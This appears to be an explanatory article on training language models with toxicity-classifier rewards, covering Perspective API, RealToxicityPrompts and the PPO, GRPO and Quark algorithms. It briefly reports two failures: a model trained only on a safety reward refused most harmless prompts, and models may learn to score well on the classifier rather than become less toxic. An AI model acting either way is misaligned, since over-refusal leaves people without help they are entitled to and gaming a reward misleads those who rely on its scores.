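# Reinforcement learning with toxicity rewards in language models

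## What does it mean to reward a language model for its toxicity score?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a formula turns that output into a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that outputs with a high reward become more common. With toxicity rewards, the output is text and the reward comes from a toxicity classifier, a second model that scores how likely people are to call a text toxic, usually from 0 to 1. Researchers use these rewards to train language models to avoid toxic text, to train models that filter toxic text by detecting or rewriting it, and to train models that write test prompts to get another model to produce toxic text, which is known as red teaming.

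### Toxic text and the people who label it

Most of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make somebody leave the conversation. The definition combines a judgement about manners with a prediction about readers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's instructions to raters joined the two parts with "or" instead of "and", so a comment could be labelled toxic for rudeness alone. They also cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds led those people to spend less time there, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxicity drives readers away.

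In practice, toxic text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. This category is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. For example, a crude remark about a politician's intelligence may well be toxic without being hate speech.

People disagree about which comments are toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. That figure overstates the disagreement over ordinary comments, because half of the sample had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where raters in a pilot study disagreed most. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times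 as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+, and they were lower for people who regularly saw others being targeted, perhaps because those people had grown used to it. Only half of the participants agreed that a comment was toxic when Perspective put the likelihood at 90%.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) examined how raters' identities affect their toxicity labels, using 25,500 news comments. A third were selected to mention no identity, and the rest to mention LGBTQ or African American people. According to the summary on the Perspective API site, raters' own identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity. A comment's toxicity therefore depends partly on who reads it, and a classifier can at best predict the judgments of a particular pool of raters.

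### From ratings to a score

Such a prediction starts from human ratings. For the largest public set, described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers read 1.8 million comments from online forums and rated each one very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. About 8% of the comments were labeled toxic. Most comments had between three and ten raters, and a few had many more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. In the version that TensorFlow distributes, a comment's toxicity label is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic, so a comment that seven out of ten raters called toxic gets 0.7.

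A classifier then learns to reproduce the fraction from the text alone. If *y* is the share of raters and *p* the model's output, the usual training error is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

which is smallest when *p* equals *y*. A well-trained classifier therefore outputs its best estimate of the share of raters who would object. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe how Jigsaw built a later version of its model in this way. They first trained a network to restore missing stretches of text, using a corpus of about 4.6 billion messages and comments mixed equally with general web pages. Then they trained it on 38 million human-labelled records, most of them English. The network reads raw bytes and has no fixed vocabulary, which makes misspellings and emoji easier to handle.

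Researchers do not fully agree on what a toxicity score means. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) interpret it as a probability, because Jigsaw had adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues deny that it corresponds to any real-world quantity. These views are closer than they appear, because Jigsaw made its adjustment on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of toxicity in that collection, the same evidence gives a probability of only about 44% in a collection where 8% of comments are toxic.

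Reinforcement learning optimizes the average raw score, so a fall in toxicity from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the reward by as much as a fall from 0.4 to 0.1, whether or not readers would find the two improvements equally large.

### Perspective API and its closure

Perspective became the usual measure of toxicity because it was free, fast and already common in other papers. Jigsaw built it for publishers and forum moderators. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that more than 1,000 partners have used the service in 18 languages, almost two billion times a day. Language model developers adopted it later. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), the Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that used it to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful training data. Hartmann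 and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, of which 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 to filter their training text.

Perspective is now in its last weeks. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says the service will end on December 31, 2026, and attributes the closure to advances in AI and shrinking demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration and names no successor, though it notes that various tools took inspiration from Perspective.

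Several classifiers could take over, each with a drawback that Hartmann and colleagues spell out:

| Candidate | What it offers | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open classifier trained on Jigsaw's public competition data | Keeps Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, covers seven languages, and scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free online service with thirteen fixed categories | OpenAI may change the model behind an unchanged name |
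| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | Open models that take a written policy as part of their input | Whoever writes the policy decides what counts as toxic |

Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which partly makes up for the service's closure when researchers evaluate models. The archive helps much less with rewards, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each new text the model produces during training. Once the service has closed, nobody will be able to rerun an experiment that used Perspective as its reward. Researchers can train their own scorer on the public ratings, and some already do. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) used two million rated texts to build one that steers a language model, and kept Perspective for the final test.

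Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised early on against using the service for automated moderation, because its models made too many errors. It recommended using them to help human moderators choose what to review. A toxicity reward goes further than automated moderation, since no moderator checks the thousands of scores used to train the language model, and the classifier's errors affect what the language model learns.

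### Writing as a series of decisions

To apply reinforcement learning, researchers treat the writing of a text as a series of decisions. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, give the standard formulation:

- The **state** is the prompt together with all the tokens written so far.
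- The **action** is the choice of the next token, which then joins the state.
- The **policy** is the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token.
- The **episode** ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

The model's choice of token is the only source of randomness between one state and the next. The problem is hard because the reward usually arrives only with the final token. In the simplest scheme that Wu and colleagues test, the reward is 1 − Perspective(*y*) for a finished text *y* and zero for every token before the last, so a text with a toxicity score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.2. If the text is 48 tokens long, that single number is the only feedback on 48 choices, although perhaps only one of them made the text toxic.

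Wu and colleagues also try a denser reward. After each sentence, they reward the model by the amount the text's toxicity score has fallen, or penalize it by the amount the score has risen. These rewards and penalties add up to the same total as before, apart from a constant, but each comes close to the words that caused it.

The other uses change only the reward formula. A model that writes test prompts can receive the toxicity score of the reply to its prompt as its reward. A model that detects toxic text can be rewarded for matching human labels, and a model that rewrites toxic text can be rewarded for lowering the text's score while keeping its meaning.

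### The usual objective

A model that maximised 1 − Perspective(*y*) and nothing else could answer every prompt with the same bland sentence and collect nearly full marks. To prevent this, researchers tie the model to its former self. The common objective is

*J*(π) = E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. *x* is a prompt from the training set, and *y* is the text that π writes in response. *R*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, and E is its average over prompts and sampled texts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀. It is the average, over texts written by π, of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)], and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number β sets how strongly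 this divergence is penalized.

The deduction is a sum of small amounts, one for each token. If the reference model gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.2, the log of the ratio is about 0.69, so choosing that token lowers the reward by 0.69β. Choosing a token that has become less likely raises the reward slightly, but the average deduction over all the model's choices is never negative.

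The objective's exact solution is a policy that gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β). Suppose the reference model continues a prompt with toxic text 5% of the time, and toxic text earns a reward of 0 while all other text earns 1. With β = 1, the best policy produces toxic text 1.9% of the time. With β = 0.2, it does so about 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,800 texts. The probability stays above zero as long as β is positive and the reference model can produce toxic text. The harmless texts all earn the same reward in this example, so their relative probabilities don't change. Actual training only approximates this solution, and a low β gives it more freedom to find texts that score well for the wrong reasons.

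The penalty is a convention, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many projects that train models to reason have switched it off entirely. Their rewards often come from checking whether an answer is correct. A toxicity score is only a guess about how people would react, so keeping the model close to ordinary language matters more when that score is the reward.

### Two ways of using the reward

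Policy-gradient methods change the language model's probabilities directly. The model writes a batch of texts, the classifier scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of the better texts more likely and those of the worse texts less likely. Lambert writes the core of the update as a product, *A* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*). The first factor measures how good action *a* turned out to be, commonly by its advantage, which is how much better it did than the average for state *s*. The second is the direction in which to shift the model's parameters to make the action more likely in that state, so a negative *A* makes the action less likely. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, the best-known algorithms of this kind, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit each update. After training, the model generates text the same way as before, without the classifier.

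Value-based methods learn to predict the Q-value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward to expect after writing token *a* in state *s*, and use it to choose tokens. Because adding a token leads to only one new state, the Q-value equals the immediate reward plus the value of that new state. Q-learning takes a state's value to be the highest Q-value among the tokens available there. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023), by Cao and colleagues, describes a method of this kind in which a text earns −1 if it ends as undesired text and 0 otherwise. A Q-value close to −1 then means that undesired text is hard to avoid after that token, so the method lowers the chance of choosing it. The language model's own parameters can stay unchanged, but the method has to consult a second set of predictions for every token.

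### The standard test

Researchers need to know how often a model writes toxic text before and after training. The usual test is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues released with their paper of the same name. They took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them for toxicity with Perspective, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt, about twelve tokens long on average. Of these prompts, 21,744 (22%) score above 0.5 and count as toxic; the other 77,272 do not. The test is severe because half of the selected sentences scored at least 0.5, compared with only 2.1% of whole documents in the same web corpus.

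The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Two measures summarise the result. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and it describes how bad the worst continuation tends to be. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Gehman and colleagues reported these figures for three OpenAI models of the time:

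| Model | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on harmless openings means that about 48% of those prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The share of individual continuations that were toxic was much lower, because small risks add up over 25 attempts. If each continuation has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance that all 25 are clean is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, which leaves a 72% chance of at least one toxic text. Even a 1% risk per continuation produces a toxicity probability of 22%.

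One can also run the calculation backwards. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 0.48 would correspond to a toxic continuation about 2.6% of the time. But some prompts are far riskier than others, and the more uneven the risk, the higher the average must be to produce the same 0.48, so 2.6% is a lower bound. For toxic prompts, the same reasoning gives at least 8%. The 0.48 is more relevant to a service that answers millions of people and has reason to care about rare bad replies, while the rate per continuation is more relevant to a single user, who mostly wants to know the risk of the next reply.

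The two measures can also change by quite different amounts. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports both for GPT-2 Large. Training with PPO lowered the expected maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.218, a drop of 43%, and the toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.044, a drop of 83%. Only the toxicity probability depends on the 0.5 threshold, and a modest fall in the worst scores can bring many of them below it.

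Both measures remain in use. *UniDetox* (2025), for instance, applied them to larger models such as LLaMA 2. Comparing results between papers is risky, however. Many researchers test on a subset of 10,000 prompts, and Wu and colleagues take the maximum over four continuations, while Gehman and colleagues take it over 25. A maximum over fewer continuations tends to be lower for any model, and Wu and colleagues' figure for the untrained GPT-2 Large is 0.192, half of the 0.385 above. Jigsaw has also changed the classifier over time, so the same text may receive a different score later.

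Perspective's toxicity score matches human judgment less closely on machine-written text than on human-written text. Three of the RealToxicityPrompts researchers judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them, with a correlation of 0.83. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65. Both samples are small, but the drop is relevant because a toxicity reward has to score text from a language model.

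## How do policy-gradient methods make a model less toxic?

A toxicity classifier scores a finished text, but the score alone doesn't show how to change the model that wrote it. Ordinary gradient training can't determine this either, because the model samples each token and gradients can't pass back through sampling. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem through trial and error.

### One training step

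Suppose the model receives a harmless opening and writes four continuations, which the classifier scores at 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 for toxicity. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting the average of 0.7 gives advantages of +0.2, +0.1, +0.2 and −0.5. The update raises the probability of every token in the first three continuations and lowers it for every token in the fourth, in proportion to each continuation's advantage. The model then writes new texts with the updated probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

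This rule follows from trying to raise the average reward. If π(*y*) is the probability of text *y*, the average reward is Σ π(*y*)*R*(*y*), and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is Σ *R*(*y*)∇π(*y*). Because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, the gradient can be written as E[*R*(*y*) ∇ log π(*y*)]. This is an average over texts the model generates, so training can estimate it by sampling. Training needs only the reward's numerical value, so any scorer works, including an online service like Perspective, whose internals are hidden from everyone outside Jigsaw.

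The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. That gives the REINFORCE gradient, which Lambert writes as

∇*J* = E[Σₜ (*G*ₜ − *b*(*s*ₜ)) ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)].

*G*ₜ is the total reward from token *t* onwards, and the baseline *b*(*s*ₜ) is an estimate of the usual reward in that state. Without a baseline, all four continuations above would have positive weights, so sampling the toxic one would make it more likely. Over a huge number of samples, the better texts would still become more likely and the toxic one less likely, since probabilities sum to 1, but the gradient estimate from any single batch would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise without changing the average gradient.

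### What PPO and GRPO add

REINFORCE has two practical weaknesses. Its formula assumes that the current policy wrote the texts, so a batch is good for only one update. And nothing stops an unlucky batch from moving the model a long way. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, addresses both by maximizing, for each token,

min(ρₜ*A*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ₜ), where ρₜ = π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_old(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ).

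Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio ρ corrects for changes to the policy since then, so training can take several steps on the same texts. Lambert gives one to four steps as common practice. The clip limits how far those steps go. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 0.10 is pushed up to 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or down to 0.08 if it is negative, and the objective is flat beyond those points. If an earlier step moved the token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the full correction applies.

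The KL penalty is still needed with clipping because clipping only compares the model with its state at the start of the batch. Many small permitted updates can add up to a very different model, and the KL penalty measures that accumulated distance from the reference model.

PPO usually uses a value model, a network that predicts from each partial text how much reward is still to come. If the prediction drops sharply after a particular word, that word gets a negative advantage, while the harmless words before it do not. The value model is another large network to train and hold in memory, alongside the policy, the reference model and the classifier.

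GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, drops the value model. It samples a group of continuations for each prompt and uses

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

for every token of continuation *i*. For the four rewards above, this gives 0.69, 0.34, 0.69 and −1.71.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make GRPO penalize harmless text as strongly as toxic text. Suppose a second prompt has four continuations that score 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.08, all plainly harmless. The gaps between these scores are a tenth of those in the earlier example, but so is the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. GRPO then pushes down the text that scored 0.08 as hard as the one that scored 0.8, though a difference of 0.07 between such low scores may be only classifier noise. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

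| Method | Source of the advantage | What it fixes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with baseline | Reward minus an average | Makes training possible with any scorer | Noisy updates, one per batch |
| PPO | Reward compared with a value model's forecast | Limits each update, reuses batches, separates good tokens from bad ones | An extra network to train |
| GRPO | Reward compared with other texts for the same prompt | Needs no value model | One advantage for the whole text, and small differences can count as much as large ones |

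### Where the training is heading

All three algorithms can serve the objective introduced earlier, *J*(π) = E[*R*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), and its exact solution takes only a few lines to derive. For a given prompt, define

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *R*(*y*) = β log[π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] + β log *Z*. Putting this into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

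*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies agree, so the best possible policy is π\*.

A prompt with just three possible continuations shows the effect for β = 0.2:

| Continuation | Probability before | Reward | exp(*R*/β) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 90.0 | 45.0 | 0.92 |
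| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.65 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The average reward rises from 0.62 to 0.86, with a KL penalty of about 0.09, for a net 0.78. A model that always wrote A would get the full reward of 0.9 but a penalty of 0.14 for moving further from the original model, leaving a slightly lower net of 0.76. The penalty thus preserves some variety. Without it, nothing in the objective would favour readable text over high-scoring gibberish.

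Only differences in reward matter here. Every 0.2 of extra reward multiplies a text's odds relative to another text by *e*, about 2.7. The same β therefore has a quite different effect when the reward runs from −1 to +1 or has no upper limit, and the experiments below use both kinds of reward.

### A reward for each sentence

Wu and colleagues' comparison of whole-text and per-sentence rewards isolates the effect of reward timing, because both schemes give the same total reward apart from a constant. If *P* is the Perspective score, the reward for sentence *j* is *P*(*y*₁…*y*ⱼ₋₁) − *P*(*y*₁…*y*ⱼ). When these rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving *P*(empty text) − *P*(*y*). The whole-text reward is 1 − *P*(*y*), so the two totals differ only by a constant, which can't change which policy is best.

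Suppose a text's toxicity is 0 at the start, 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.55 after three. The sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, which sum to −0.55. The whole-text reward is 0.45, exactly 1 more than that sum. But the whole-text scheme gives all three sentences the same 0.45, while the sentence-level scheme mainly penalizes the second, which added almost all the toxicity.

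Sentence rewards would make no difference if the value model were perfect, because it would already forecast a low reward after the second sentence, and the advantages would be the same under both schemes. Real value models are imperfect, and Wu and colleagues lacked the memory for a large one, so they used the smallest GPT-2 to forecast rewards for GPT-2 Large. A better value model might have achieved some of the same improvement without sentence rewards.

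The gain was still large. The table compares both schemes with GeDi and DExperts, which leave the language model unchanged and use additional models to adjust its token probabilities during generation. Toxicity is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity is measured with the larger GPT-2 XL.

| System | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 0.192 | 9.58 |
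| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The whole-text reward cut toxicity by 32% and the sentence rewards cut it by 58%, with almost no loss of fluency. The variety of word pairs barely changed (0.947 before training, 0.949 after training with sentence rewards). Since both schemes have the same optimum, the whole-text runs must have stopped well short of it. Toxicity also fell much faster with sentence rewards in Wu and colleagues' training curves, though they don't quantify the speed-up. The drawback of sentence rewards is that the classifier has to score each text several times.

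The texts in this experiment were at most 48 tokens long, enough for perhaps two or three sentences, so most of the improvement came from just one or two additional rewards per text. Longer replies might benefit more. However, Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well on Perspective rather than becoming less toxic.

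### Sorting texts by reward

Another way to escape PPO's complications is to avoid advantages altogether. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, presented an algorithm that repeats three operations:

1. The current model writes continuations, and Perspective scores them. All scored texts go into a growing pool.
2. The algorithm sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five equal parts, each with its own label, a special token that the model learns to interpret.
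3. The model trains on the pool in the ordinary way, by predicting each text from its prompt with the label placed in front. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model.

After training, the user always supplies the label of the best fifth. The model has still learned from toxic texts, but it associates them with labels that nobody will use. Quark needs no value model and no clipping. It uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't matter whether a text scored 0.9 is twice as bad as one scored 0.45, which we can't determine from Perspective's scores.

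Lu and colleagues compared Quark with PPO on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each. They also tested both methods on creative-writing prompts that were not used in training.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Toxicity probability, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 |
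| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 |

Quark did better on every measure in the table, with fewer parameters and less training time. Human raters comparing pairs of continuations picked Quark's and PPO's as less toxic equally often on the standard test prompts (12% each), but picked Quark's more often on the creative-writing prompts (15% to 8%). Lu and colleagues' statement that raters found Quark less toxic than all the other methods therefore holds for the creative-writing prompts but not for the standard ones. On the standard prompts, raters more often judged Quark's text more fluent (28% to 18%) and more relevant (22% to 14%).

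The size of the drop from the untrained model is less certain than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues took the GPT-2 row from an earlier paper and scored PPO and Quark themselves in 2022, and Perspective may have changed in between. PPO's reduction in expected maximum toxicity is 43% instead of 59% when measured against the untrained score of 0.385 in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations*.

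### Larger models and conversations

Much of the later work builds on Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* (2023), which applied PPO to models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The first obstacle was that toxic text is rare. On a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, four small models had mean toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020, and a model can learn almost nothing from a batch of uniformly clean texts. The tutorial therefore kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3.

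The reward came from a hate-speech classifier that sorts text into "neutral" and "toxic". Hugging Face tried several formulas and found that training ran most smoothly with the raw output for "neutral", the number the classifier computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. A likely reason is that probabilities flatten out near 1. If the raw output for "toxic" stays at zero, raising the one for "neutral" from 4 to 8 lifts the probability only from 0.982 to 0.9997, so a reward based on probability would barely change. But a raw output has no upper limit, so the model can keep increasing its reward long after its text has become harmless.

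Hugging Face then tested each model on 400 toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, letting it add 30 tokens to each:

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% |

The result for the largest model, GPT-J, may be chance. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the difference between two means of 400 samples has a standard error of roughly 0.02, if the samples are treated as independent. GPT-J's improvement of 0.019 is within that margin, while the 2.7-billion-parameter model's improvement is about five times its standard error. Hugging Face suggested using larger batches and updating more of the network's layers, since it had frozen some layers to fit GPT-J on one graphics card. The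 larger models were also prone to collapse if the learning rate was too high. The experiment therefore shows only that this recipe did not transfer well, not that detoxification gets harder with size.

In conversation, even a polite "I agree" can be toxic if it answers a toxic remark. Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024), in *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward to catch such cases for BlenderBot, a small chatbot with 90 million parameters. Perspective and a second classifier trained on implicit hate speech first score the reply alone. If their combined result is non-toxic, a third classifier scores the reply together with the conversation. The reward is −1 for a toxic reply and +1 for any other.

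Villate-Castillo and colleagues looked for prompts that elicit toxic replies by feeding the chatbot 1.5 million comments from the forum 4chan, and about 14% of them did. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with PPO. During training, two versions always chose the most probable next token, and the third sampled at random from the more probable ones.

| Training run | Toxic replies on test prompts |
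|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.9% |
| Most probable token, 20% of one class and 80% of the other | 10.9% |
| Random sampling, same 80/20 mixture | 4.9% |
| Most probable token, half toxic and half non-toxic data | 5.9% |

If a chatbot always gives its most probable reply during training, it never tries an alternative, so training can discourage a bad reply but has no better one to reinforce. Random sampling with the same data left fewer than half as many toxic replies as this method, which fits this explanation. Automatic scores for coherence and grammar rose slightly in every run.

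Even the best run was far from the theoretical optimum. At that optimum, rewards of −1 and +1 with β = 0.2, the value used here, would multiply the odds against a toxic reply by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, reducing a 99% chance of a toxic reply to less than 0.5%. Training longer did not close the gap. The best policies appeared between the 10th and 20th of 100 rounds, after which the chatbot's replies depended less and less on what people wrote, and it fell back on a stock reply asking them what they meant. The study describes no measure of toxicity besides the classifiers used for the reward, so nobody knows how human readers would have judged the 4.9%.

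### When people's preferences are the reward

Well before the BlenderBot study, OpenAI had taken a different route with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used no toxicity score as a reward. Around 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. For a preferred reply *y*₁ and a rejected reply *y*₂, its training error was

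−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ turns the difference in reward into a probability that people prefer the first reply. PPO with a KL penalty then trained the language model on *r*. Toxic text earned a low reward only insofar as the contractors ranked it below the alternatives.

On RealToxicityPrompts, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than a GPT-3 of the same size. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, and it reduced toxicity only when the instructions called for it. A reward of 1 − Perspective(*y*), in contrast, penalizes toxic text whatever the instructions are and does not reward following them.

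### What developers reward now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers still use toxicity scores directly as rewards, but often to test training algorithms. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reused Hugging Face's task and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to test a filter that drops samples likely to push the model in the wrong direction. The filter removed about half the samples in each round, and the model needed fewer than half as many rounds to overtake standard PPO, which cut the time roughly fourfold. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea by tracing a sample's effect through later rounds of training, and also reported faster learning and better final results than standard PPO on a detoxification task.

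*Dr. Post-Training* (2026) builds on the same tutorial and improves on the older studies by measuring toxicity with a classifier separate from the reward. But that classifier, da-electra-hatespeech-detection, is made for Danish, judging by its name, and the texts are in English. Its scores can be used to rank training algorithms only if it also works on English.

Other recent detoxification methods don't use a toxicity reward. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that cause toxic output, then steer or retrain them. They report up to 5.34% more toxicity reduction than competing methods. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected continuations and removes the internal features that distinguish the two. Some work on rewriting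 toxic text still includes a classifier's score in the reward. *Text Detoxification* (2025), for example, combines that score with one for preserving meaning and trains with GRPO.

Published accounts suggest that companies training large chatbots use rewards broader than toxicity. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models. One predicts which of two replies is more helpful and was trained on 66,000 pairs. The other scores each reply on its own and was trained on 106,000 prompts whose replies were labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. This second model is similar to a toxicity classifier. The main difference is that it is trained to detect unsafe replies, which can be courteous.

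Such a safety score works badly as the only reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compared two rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The simple one gave 1 point if a safety classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward used a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe output and at −5 for refusals. Training used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole response. Before training, the developers discarded prompts for which all eight trial responses were safe or all eight were unsafe, because when every response in a group has the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them.

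| Qwen3-4B, answering without a reasoning phase | Safe, by a large model's judgment | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

If the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model refused about 2,135 of them. Only 2,000 were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The hybrid reward removed that problem but made the model less safe. The size of the safety loss is unclear because scores from the two judges, neither of which had supplied the reward, differ by almost 12 points.

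OpenAI combines helpfulness and safety by multiplying their scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for safety-related prompts in GPT-5 as *r* = *h* · *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with a written policy, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, for a reward of only 0.2, whereas a toxicity reward would give it nearly the maximum score. A refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative can score much higher than a curt one. This training covers more than hate speech, and more than half of the roughly 9,000 prompts in OpenAI's evaluation concern illicit activity.

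Rewards can also come from rubrics, which are written grading criteria that another language model applies. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents with rubric rewards and GRPO, found that coarser rewards gave too little guidance. But adding criteria creates conflicts between them. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the term "criterion bleeding" for cases where a model satisfies one criterion, such as safety, at the expense of another, such as helpfulness.

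Such a rubric can leave out toxicity almost entirely. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the grader rates from 1 to 5 how fully a response carries out a harmful request, and slurs appear only as one example of harmful content, alongside scams and malware. Because tone doesn't affect the grade, a polite phishing email would get a 5, the worst grade, while a refusal full of insults would get a 1.

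## How do Q-values steer a model away from toxic text?

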